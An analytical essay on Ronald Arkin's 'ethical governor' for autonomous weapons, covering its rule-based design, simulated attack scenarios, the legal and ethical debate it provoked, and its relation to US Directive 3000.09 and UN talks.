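# The influence of Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" on the debate over autonomous weapons

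## What was the ethical governor, and what did it assume?

The ethical governor is software for armed robots. It checks each lethal action that a robot's control system proposes against coded rules, and blocks the action if it would break the laws of war or the robot's orders. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed it with his laboratory between 2006 and 2009 and ran it only in simulation. He intended it for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Lawyers, military ethicists, campaigners and engineers have argued over the governor ever since, largely because it was based on the claim that robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

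The US Army Research Office paid for the three-year project. The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes two tasks. The first was an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, and 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. The second task was to build an artificial "conscience" for a robot.

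Arkin set out the overall architecture in a 2007 technical report. Two years later Arkin and two students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, described a prototype of the governor in a second report, and in May 2009 Arkin published a book on the whole project, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The governor, the last check before the robot fires, is one of four components in the book's design. Park lists the others in *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of the book: an "ethical behavioral control" that keeps the robot from selecting unlawful actions, an "ethical adaptor" that revises the robot's constraints after it acts, and a "responsibility advisor" that makes it possible to hold a human responsible when the robot does wrong.

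### The legal terms

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains the IHL rules for fighting in *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017).

Distinction, which Arkin calls discrimination, is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them unable to fight, and are then called *hors de combat*, "out of the fight".

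The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no numerical threshold for excessive harm.

Military necessity permits only the kind and degree of force that a legitimate military purpose requires. It does not permit measures that IHL otherwise prohibits, according to the ICRC's glossary *IHL for Media professionals* (2016).

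Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given mission. They are not part of IHL, but they must comply with it. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues note in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US commanders draw them up with military lawyers. The rules can be stricter than the law. According to the textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement*, commanders use them to put some targets off limits and to restrict force in some places.

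### How the governor decides

The governor sits between the robot's control system and the hardware that carries out its commands. It checks attacks that another part of the robot has proposed. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe bounds.

Formally, no action that the robot carries out may belong to P, the set of all unethical lethal actions. If a proposed action ρ belongs to P, the governor replaces it with the null response, and the robot does not fire.

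To test whether ρ belongs to P, the governor turns sensor data, details of the target and the mission, and any outside intelligence into short logical statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The robot's perception system has to supply each possible target as a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ is the degree of certainty in that class. Before the mission, its planners set a threshold τ for each class. A target with a λ below τ is not eligible for attack, though the robot can manoeuvre for a better look. The 2009 report left open how outside intelligence should change λ, but Arkin, Ulam and Duncan expected the method to be probabilistic.

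The rules are records in a database. Each has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin (the laws of war or the rules of engagement), a human-readable description, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical expression. For instance, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the laws of war are stored in long-term memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Rules of engagement are stored in short-term memory because they differ from mission to mission. The switch makes it possible for operators to override a rule.

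The governor checks the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any active one applies. If none applies, it permits the attack only when at least one active obligation to fire also holds, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without such an obligation, the robot carries on with its mission. Rules of engagement mostly restrict force, so it is unusual that Arkin's design also uses them to supply the reason for firing.

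An attack that passes both tests goes to a part of the software that estimates collateral damage. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release point from which that weapon would do so. It throws out release points that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the point with the lowest total. Then it compares that total with a ceiling, which depends on how important the target is:

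| Military necessity of the target | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The software first looks for the least harmful way to use the most effective weapon. It tries a less effective weapon only if the damage would still exceed the table's ceiling, and it calls off the attack if every weapon would exceed it. At level 5, the table has no ceiling.

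This step draws on two moral ideas. The table stands in for proportionality, and the search for the least harmful release point comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. That principle requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths, even at some risk to themselves, as well as to avoid intending them.

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan invented the table's thresholds and the weapon data for the demonstration. They gave a chain gun a 2% chance of stopping a small convoy, a Hellfire missile 20%, and a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb 90%. In their data, the bomb can harm noncombatants up to 2,000 feet away, and the missile up to 20 feet.

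When an attack fails a test, the governor suppresses it and reports which rule the attack would have broken, so that the robot's planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative.

### Two simulated attacks

The laboratory tested the prototype in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions. A simulated unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a set route over an area with two kill zones. It was authorized to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside the zones. There were no high-priority targets in the area, so the researchers set military necessity at level 2. They also set the control system to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could hold back an attack.

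In one scenario, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a kill zone and the aircraft has identified them with confidence, so the control system orders an attack. Because the software counts a cemetery as a cultural landmark, the governor's list of statements includes one that the target is close to such a landmark. This triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property. The governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason, without assessing proportionality.

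In the other, harder scenario, the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy in the second kill zone, with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and an obligation requires the attack: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The governor therefore searches for an acceptable release point, starting with the GBU-12 bomb. It rejects one point because the blast would damage the hospital, and others because the damage to the apartment building would exceed what the necessity of the target allows. It then finds a point from which the bomb would spare both buildings but not the taxi, whose occupants may die. No release point reduces the expected civilian casualties to zero, but the table allows limited damage for a target of this importance, so the governor permits the attack.

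The convoy case shows most clearly that the governor is meant to allow civilian deaths that the law would permit, while keeping them as few as possible. Arkin and colleagues were still using the same convoy, hospital and taxi as their worked example more than a decade later.

### Why Arkin expected robots to do better than soldiers

Neither scenario compares the robot with a human. Arkin made that comparison separately, most fully in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 article for military ethicists. His argument rests as much on the failings of soldiers as on the promise of machines. He reviews a long record of atrocities and a US Army survey of soldiers' attitudes in Iraq, and concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war under the strain of combat.

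According to this argument, a robot has a large advantage over a soldier because it does not need to protect itself. Soldiers who are unsure whether someone is armed may shoot because waiting could kill them. A robot can wait or move closer, and a commander can accept losing it. In his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin describes this as taking on risk for the sake of the noncombatant, which soldiers are trained to do but some find hard in practice.

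Engineers can also leave fear, anger and the wish for revenge out of autonomous weapons. They may be able to leave out "scenario fulfillment" too, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin says this probably played a part when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin expected robots to have better sensors than human eyes and ears, including radar that works through walls and detectors for sound and ground vibration. He also expected them to combine information from many sources before firing, far faster than a person could. He thought that robots serving alongside soldiers could record and report violations, and that their presence alone might discourage some.

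All of this was about future machines. *Ethical Robots in Warfare* (Arkin, 2009) predicted that robots would "ultimately" behave more humanely than people in combat, and called "ultimately" the key word. Arkin did not expect the robots to be perfect or to replace soldiers in every task. They would work beside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, in wars between states rather than in the counterinsurgencies of the time. The conclusions of the 2007 report, reprinted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008), described the effort as "very preliminary".

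### Five assumptions

The design and the case for it depend on five assumptions.

1. Machines can identify lawful targets reliably and know how certain they are. The governor acts on identifications that other parts of the robot have to supply. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan were open about this: they called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research", and believed that it was ultimately possible despite the fog of war.

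2. Programmers can write the law as explicit rules. Each prohibition has to become a logical expression, and proportionality has to become a calculation with a ceiling. Arkin put the translation of treaties and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use on a list of "daunting problems" still to solve.

3. Such machines could break the law less often than soldiers. Arkin told *The New York Times* in 2008 that this was the hypothesis of the research: "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can."

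4. Autonomous weapons are coming anyway. Arkin argued that the pace of combat was leaving remote operators too little time to decide whether to shoot, and that militaries would hand more of those decisions to machines. Slides that Arkin presented to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) in 2014 carry the heading "Lethal Autonomy is Inevitable" and name an international treaty or prohibition as the only possible way to prevent it. Arkin held this view while also supporting a moratorium.

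5. The right standard is the soldier comparison, with humans remaining responsible. By this standard a robot is acceptable if it obeys IHL as well as or better than human soldiers, even if it sometimes gets things wrong. Because a robot is not a moral agent, Arkin wrote, a human must always bear the ultimate responsibility for its use, whether that person is a scientist, an industrialist, a policymaker, a commander or a soldier.

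## How did lawyers and military ethicists respond to it?

The people who looked hardest at the governor's design were mostly critics who thought it could not work. Lawyers and ethicists who opposed a ban on autonomous weapons made less use of the governor. Some repeated Arkin's claim that robots could behave better than soldiers, and one of the main legal defences of the weapons hardly mentions Arkin.

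The argument began in specialist journals. In 2010 the *Journal of Military Ethics* published Arkin's case for ethical autonomy and, in the same volume, "Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting" by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The military ethicist George Lucas, in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013), listed the "Arkin-Sharkey debate" as one of three prominent disputes over new military technology. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), presented most of his literature survey as two rounds of argument between Arkin and his critics. Sparrow supported a ban, so this framing is good evidence that critics had come to see Arkin as the person they had to answer.

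Authors could cite Arkin without taking an interest in how the governor worked. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, gives six reasons why robots might one day outperform soldiers, all from Arkin's book. Arkin and Lucas were among its eleven authors, so the article is better evidence that Arkin's argument reached a law review than that outsiders adopted it.

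### Can a program judge proportionality?

The governor reached a much larger audience in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. It discusses two proposals for making such weapons obey the law: the governor, which has its own heading, and "strong AI", meaning machines that reason as generally as people do.

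Human Rights Watch's account of the governor is short but fair, and includes Arkin's admission that it was too early to know whether the mechanism would work. The organization then argued that robots would be unable to follow the law even with such mechanisms. It objected to any program that tried to apply the law, rather than to the details of Arkin's.

To tell combatants from civilians, a soldier often has to work out what someone intends, because many fighters wear no uniform and civilians can become lawful targets through what they do. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children and yells at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

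Better technology could in principle overcome that objection. Human Rights Watch expected that it never would, because a machine without emotions could not understand people well enough. Its position depended as much on this prediction about technology as on its interpretation of the law.

Proportionality is a harder problem for the governor because the law requires judgment. Human Rights Watch quoted Peter Asaro, who has written widely on military robots, as saying that the rule is "abstract, not easily quantified" and depends on context and subjective estimates of value. It also quoted Sharkey, who warned that a vast number of circumstances could arise at once in combat and make a robot behave in chaotic, deadly ways. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty calls proportionality a matter of "common sense and good faith for military commanders". The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia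 judged it by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

Human Rights Watch thought people were better suited than any algorithm to the judgments that an attack in a city can require. For example, an autonomous aircraft that found an enemy leader there would have to keep revising its estimate of the harm as cars came and went, or if a school bus drove into the area. It would also have to decide what killing that leader was worth, which differs from one leader to another and from one moment of the war to the next.

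Human Rights Watch also used Arkin's own research to argue against him. The Martens Clause, which treaties on the laws of war have included since 1899, leaves people in cases that no treaty covers under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". As evidence of public conscience, Human Rights Watch cited Arkin's opinion survey, in which most respondents rejected killing by autonomous robots and found weapons less acceptable as human control decreased. Human Rights Watch repeated Arkin's caution that the sample was too small for firm statistics, and conceded that such evidence does not create binding law.

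Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied within three months in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He pointed out that the Martens Clause applies only where no treaty covers the issue, and that treaties now govern most questions about weapons. His argument seems stronger, because the survey shows that many people disliked the idea of autonomous weapons but doesn't show that the weapons would be illegal.

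Schmitt mainly objected that Human Rights Watch had confused two kinds of illegality. The law bans some weapons outright, such as biological weapons. Others are lawful, but people can use them unlawfully, as when someone shoots a civilian with a rifle. He argued that even a robot that could not tell a soldier from a civilian would be lawful against a tank formation in an empty desert, though sending it down a busy road would be a crime.

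Schmitt conceded more on proportionality. He argued that software could estimate civilian harm, since US forces already had a procedure for estimating it from the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people were inside. But that procedure only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack. The officer still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage, which keeps changing. For example, destroying a command post gains more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, even if the attack is likely to kill five civilians in either case. Schmitt thought machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of this kind soon.

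Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, an army officer who taught at the same college, developed the reply into a full article, *Out of the Loop* (2013). They argued that a human makes the proportionality judgment beforehand. Someone decides, for instance, that destroying an enemy tank in intense fighting would justify the death of one civilian, and programs that limit into the weapon. If the limit is wrong for the day's fighting, the commander changes it or doesn't use the weapon.

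Schmitt and Thurnher described such limits as "shut-down criteria", closer to rules of engagement than to the legal test. The commander must know which values the software contains and judge whether they suit the place. The more time passes after the last human input, the harder it is to call the decision reasonable, because people in the target area may have changed their habits.

Schmitt and Thurnher never name the governor, and their argument does not rely on it. Their footnotes cite Arkin's book for facts about existing military robots and for the idea that a robot could sacrifice itself to make an enemy reveal himself. Another footnote mentions proposals for "ethical brakes" on weapons but cites other authors for them.

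Their scheme looks like the governor's necessity table, which sets limits on damage. The similarity isn't evidence of borrowing, because the US procedure for estimating damage already used thresholds. But the table illustrates well what the two sides disagree about.

In the convoy simulation, the governor approved a bomb that might kill the people in the taxi, because the table permits low damage at level 2, which Arkin's laboratory had chosen beforehand. On Schmitt and Thurnher's account, the legal judgment came from whoever chose level 2 and decided how much damage counts as low, not from the software, and those people must answer for it.

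Human Rights Watch's argument implies that nobody made the proportionality judgment, because nobody weighed those passengers against that convoy at the time. If the convoy had been retreating from a lost battle, destroying it might have been worth much less, but the table would have produced the same result unless someone had changed the convoy's level.

Both accounts raise a problem for level 5 of the table, which sets no limit on civilian harm. The law forbids excessive civilian harm whatever the target is, so no target can justify unlimited harm. Better numbers in the other rows would not correct this legal error.

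A similar issue arises when a target's identity is in doubt, because the law then presumes that a person is a civilian. Schmitt and Thurnher took "doubt" to mean enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They thought software could calculate how likely a target is to be lawful, lowering the figure for someone the size of a child and raising it for someone firing a weapon. But a person would have to choose the cut-off, and the right one depends on how intense the fighting is. The governor's certainty threshold τ has the same limitation.

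The assumption that programmers can write the law as explicit rules is therefore only partly right. A ban on attacking cultural property converts quite well into a logical expression, as the cemetery scenario showed. For proportionality, neither side in 2013 expected software to take over the commander's judgment soon. Schmitt and Thurnher defended software that enforces a limit set by a human, for as long as conditions stay close to what that human expected. The governor could enforce such a limit, but whether its attacks were lawful would then depend heavily on who had set the numbers and how recently.

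### The soldier comparison becomes a test

Arkin's standard of comparison lasted longer among ethicists than his design did. Lucas, who taught at the US Naval Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School, turned it into the "Arkin test". He says he coined the term, and refers readers to an article he published in 2011. He modelled the test on the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. A robot passes the Arkin test if it complies with the laws of war and its rules of engagement at least as reliably as people do in similar circumstances.

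Arkin had set out to build an artificial conscience, but Lucas wrote that "we neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical". He wanted them to be safe, reliable and lawful. His "modified" version of Arkin's test covers only what a machine does, so a robot could pass equally well with or without a governor.

The test is one of eleven precepts that Lucas offered as an emerging consensus. Under it, a robot that passes may lawfully replace a human, and using the robot becomes a moral duty if it also lowers the risk to one's own side and improves compliance with the law. Developers would have to set numerical benchmarks for human performance in advance, and their robots would have to meet or exceed them. Lucas proposed no figures, and without them nobody can determine whether a robot has passed.

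Another precept, which Lucas credits to Asaro, forbids letting a machine decide to attack without human oversight. A robot could therefore have passed the test, and even outperformed every soldier, and still need a human supervisor. This requirement removes much of the independence that Arkin's design was meant to make safe. The consensus also seems to have been weaker than Lucas hoped, since Asaro was campaigning for a ban that Lucas rejected as premature and unenforceable.

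Schmitt and Thurnher made a version of the soldier comparison on legal grounds alone. They argued that autonomous weapons may not be held to a higher legal standard than weapons that humans operate, and that the standard for both is reasonableness, not perfection. Attackers must also choose the means that will do least harm to civilians, provided they lose no military advantage. If a human-operated weapon would do the same job with less harm and no serious added risk to its operator, using the robot is illegal. If the robot would do less harm, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

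Schmitt and Thurnher added cases where human judgment had failed, including the USS *Vincennes*, which Arkin also cites. The ship's computers correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Human Rights Watch had argued that compassion restrains soldiers, who might hold fire against an armed child even when the law allows them to shoot. Schmitt and Thurnher responded by citing Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur, where unchecked emotion had instead led to killing. Comparing human soldiers with autonomous weapons would require knowing how often emotion protects civilians and how often it leads to their deaths, which examples like these cannot establish.

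Sparrow rejected Arkin's standard of comparing robots with human soldiers. He argued that nobody can excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. We expect soldiers to obey the law completely, even though they often fail, because they have the power and freedom to do so. On this view, Arkin's comparison is enough only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

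Sparrow's argument conflicts with Schmitt and Thurnher's less directly than it seems to. The law's reasonableness standard excuses honest mistakes, while Sparrow was writing about deliberate and negligent killing. The disagreement is over whether a commander who launches a robot knowing that it will misidentify a small share of its targets has made an honest mistake or has killed deliberately or negligently. Calling that commander negligent seems harsh if soldiers would misidentify more.

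Arkin's survey also raises a problem for the comparison with soldiers, because most respondents wanted robots held to a higher standard, while a robot can pass the Arkin test by doing only as well as soldiers do. The comparison also leaves out the option of having a machine advise the person who decides whether to fire. If the machine were better than people at recognising civilians, an army could get much of the benefit without handing over the decision.

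### Who answers for a robot's mistake?

Arkin made the comparison on the condition that humans remain responsible, but critics doubted that anyone could meet this condition. Marchant and colleagues summarise Sparrow's early argument that if a robot commits a war crime, there are serious difficulties with blaming any of the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine. They also report Asaro's doubt that punishing a robot could mean anything. Human Rights Watch added that the law holds commanders liable for a subordinate's crimes only in particular circumstances, chiefly when they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to act. It thought this doctrine was poorly suited to robots.

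Schmitt argued that humans remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do, because humans program and launch them. In his view, an operator who sends a robot that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded area commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as does any commander who ordered it.

Opponents of a ban disagreed about when a weapon's designers should be held responsible for war crimes. Schmitt and Thurnher would hold them responsible only if they had specifically designed the weapon to commit such crimes. Lucas would let courts treat reckless design or faked test results as war crimes, and would leave malfunctions that involved no such misconduct to product liability law, with compensation for the victims.

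Nobody is guilty, still, if a careful commander launches a well-tested robot and it kills civilians in a way that no one foresaw. The same can happen when a missile loses guidance, so the objection is strong only if autonomy makes such cases much more common or much harder to trace.

By 2016 Sparrow himself had stopped basing his case on responsibility. He called the argument controversial and suspected that it depends on a richer idea of machine autonomy than he was now using. He thought some of the weapons then in early development would have no agency of their own and would simply carry out their users' intentions. The governor's check fits that description fairly well. It applies written rules and reports which one blocked an attack, so its refusals are easier to trace than those of a system that has learned its own criteria.

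### Respect for the people a robot kills

Sparrow's article is the most useful test of Arkin's case because it concedes so much to him. Sparrow thought critics had underrated how well autonomous weapons could work in restricted settings. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilians, and aircraft, tanks and artillery have distinctive shapes and radar or infrared signatures. If commanders confined a robot to a "kill box" containing such targets, it might even be more reliable than people.

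He did not extend this concession to cities, or to recognising when an enemy has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. It would probably not cover Arkin's convoy scenario, because civilians were close to the target.

Sparrow was dismissive of the governor. He argued that it does nothing to help a robot identify what it sees, and that it treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority, which moral philosophers have never managed to produce. Whether a killing is murder depends on intention, legitimacy and justice, and he did not expect computers to apply such concepts reliably in the foreseeable future. This is a good objection to calling the software "ethical". It has less force against Lucas's version of the project, which requires only lawful behaviour, though the legal requirement of proportionality raises part of the same problem.

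Sparrow also rejected the idea that a robot could refer difficult cases to a human. He argued that waiting for an answer would give up the speed and the independence from radio links that make autonomy attractive to armies, and that a machine unable to make moral judgments reliably could not be trusted to detect when its judgment was unreliable. The second argument seems too strong as a general rule, because it is easier to detect that an image is blurred than to interpret it, and the governor's certainty score λ is meant for such cases. The argument is much more convincing when the image is clear but the machine misses what matters. For example, the governor held its fire at the funeral only because someone had listed cemeteries as cultural landmarks.

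Sparrow's remaining objection comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat the people we attack as persons. When a robot selects the target, it can seem that nobody has considered the victim as a person. Sparrow found that this objection does not work as it stands, because an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows who will die, and someone who lays a mine cannot know. If using those weapons is compatible with treating the victims as persons, using a robot might be too, as a tool of the officer who launches it.

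Sparrow therefore considered whether using robots to kill expresses disrespect for the people killed. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead no suffering, yet people widely regard it as a war crime because it shows contempt for the victim's humanity. Convention partly determines what counts as contempt, and Sparrow cited a public opinion survey that found strong hostility to allowing robots to kill. He concluded that sending a robot to kill people does express disrespect for them, and that this is enough to support a ban, even though the philosophical case is weaker than critics had claimed.

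Improving the governor would not answer this objection, because it applies equally to a robot that never breaks the law. But the objection rests on public attitudes, the same sort of evidence that Human Rights Watch took from Arkin's survey, and those attitudes can change. If people came to believe that robots spared many more civilians than soldiers do, they might start to see sending soldiers as more disrespectful than sending robots.

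## Did it influence Directive 3000.09 or the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

Nothing in the text of Directive 3000.09 suggests that the governor influenced it. The governor puts a check against unlawful attacks inside the machine, while the directive leaves legal judgment to people and uses testing and senior review to keep the machine predictable. Arkin was more visible in the UN talks, where he argued in person that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. But those talks have stalled over whether to negotiate binding rules, and his argument doesn't seem to have settled that question.

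### What the directive required in 2012

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. That report drew attention to the governor, but almost certainly too late to affect the directive.

The central rule of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't say which level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack, so a commander's judgment might consist of choosing the area, the kind of target and the time, and then launching the weapon.

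The directive also requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt. If engineers change a weapon after its first operational tests, they must test it again to check that its safety features still work. The stated purpose is to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected, need only the normal approval for new equipment. So do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets, and weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Any other weapon needs the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. Lawyers must review the weapon at both stages. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy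 secretary can waive the other requirements, but not the legal review.

A real version of Arkin's simulated aircraft would have needed this senior review, even with a governor on board. The reviewers could have approved it, because the directive doesn't ban any class of weapon.

### How the directive compares with the governor

| Issue | Ethical governor | 2012 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Following the law in an attack | Software tests each proposed attack against coded rules | The people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement |
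| Legal review | Programmers write the law into a database | Lawyers review the weapon before development and before fielding |
| Uncertain targets | The robot may not attack below a set level of certainty | No numerical threshold; the weapon must work as expected in realistic tests |
| When the machine must stop | The attack breaks a rule, no order requires it, or the expected damage is too high | The weapon can't finish the attack within the time its commander intended |
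| What the operator learns | Which rule blocked the attack | The status of the system, in a form the operator can trace |
| Human control | Operators can switch rules on and off | Operators need clear procedures to switch functions on and off |

The rule closest to the governor requires a weapon that runs out of time to end the attack or ask a person for further input, much as the governor suppresses an attack and reports back. But the limit concerns time, so a weapon could meet it while attacking a hospital. Another rule forbids semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets if they lose contact with their operators. That rule keeps the choice of target with a person, whereas Arkin designed the governor for robots that choose their own targets.

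An armed force could install a governor and still comply with the directive. It would have to test the governor like any other software, and might have to repeat some tests whenever new rules of engagement changed how the robot behaved. The commander would still have a duty to follow the law even if the governor approved an attack, which is close to Schmitt and Thurnher's position.

### Is there any sign of borrowing?

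The directive lists eight references, all of them other Defense Department documents, so the absence of Arkin's name is only weak evidence that his work did not influence it.

Arkin's work could have reached the directive's drafters through the Defense Department, which issued the directive. The department's Army Research Office had paid for Arkin's project, and Arkin delivered the final report three years before the directive. But policy officials may not have read it. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive, according to the introduction to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Proof of influence would have to come from members of that group or from its papers.

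The new directive cited the department's existing directives on buying weapons, military training and the law of war, and applied their procedures to autonomous weapons. Its drafters could have required legal review, testing and trained operators without having heard of the governor.

### Arkin's "quasi-moratorium"

In the 2013 essay on the plight of the noncombatant, Arkin wrote that the directive restricted certain classes of lethal robots and appeared "tantamount to a quasi-moratorium". That description is too strong, because the directive sets out the process for getting a lethal autonomous weapon approved and doesn't require anyone to wait.

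It was quite accurate as a description of what happened over the next decade. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 reissue, counted 11 extra requirements in the senior review and reported that no part of the department had even tried to meet them. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that nobody had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. CSIS took the lack of applicants as evidence of how demanding the review was, but it could also mean that the armed services did not yet want such weapons or were unsure what the policy allowed.

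In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to adopt a moratorium on autonomous weapons. Arkin supported the idea as a way to make sure the technology met international standards before anyone considered deploying it. He told campaigners that they would do better to ask for a moratorium than for a ban, though he found even a moratorium hard to imagine unless the weapons clearly broke the laws of war.

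Arkin's doubts about a ban were partly humanitarian. He thought that if research showed robots protect civilians better than soldiers do, there could be a moral duty to use them. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch had claimed a similar duty to use precision-guided bombs in cities, and thought it inconsistent of the organization to demand a ban before anyone had done the research.

He also thought a ban would be unenforceable. Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139, without success, and weapons with some autonomy, such as the Patriot missile system, were already in service. He preferred to control how armies used the technology, and to change the law only once someone had shown that existing IHL was inadequate. But he did not oppose a ban in principle, and said he would accept one if international society wanted it.

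These positions fit together less well than Arkin suggests. States would find a moratorium hard to enforce for much the same reasons as a ban. They would also have to agree on a test for when robots had become good enough, and on who would run it. Arkin reads existing law as already forbidding the use of these weapons until they can show adequate distinction and proportionality, so the main thing a moratorium could add is a shared way of checking this, which his essay doesn't describe.

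### The humanitarian argument at the UN

Arkin's argument about civilians was easier to use in a policy dispute than his software, because it didn't depend on a particular design. Heyns called for a moratorium but accepted that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban, arguing that it could prevent forms of automation that would make force more precise and less harmful to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher made a similar point that year. Several versions of the argument were in circulation, so a government that used it later could have taken it from someone other than Arkin.

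The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Governments heard the idea directly from Arkin at the first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014, where he debated Sharkey.

In 2018 the United States submitted a paper to the UN talks on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons technology. It said that machines could reduce the need for troops to fire at once in self-defence, which is close to Arkin's claim that a robot can wait before firing because it need not protect itself. Other examples, such as munitions that destroy themselves if they miss their target, have little to do with his work. The paper suggests that the United States found the humanitarian argument useful, but it is weaker evidence that the country wanted an ethical governor.

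### The 2023 reissue

The department reissued the directive in January 2023. An official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The new directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and still places the duty to follow the law of war on the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon. Neither its policy statement nor the responsibilities it assigns to officials include an onboard legal check.

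One revision brings the directive slightly closer to the governor. The 2012 version required a weapon to stop or request input if it could not finish an attack in time. The 2023 version adds limits on geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", all consistent with the commander's intentions. A commander who marked a cemetery as off limits could expect the weapon to stay away from it, as the governor did in the funeral scenario. But the weapon would be following the commander's intentions, which might not match the law.

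The reissue also requires AI in weapons to comply with five ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. One is that AI should be "governable", which sounds like Arkin's term but means that systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be switched off if they behave in unintended ways. In the funeral scenario, the control system ordered the attack it was designed to order, so nothing unintended happened before the governor intervened.

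Outsiders have seen little of how the department applies these rules. Officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### The order to rewrite the directive

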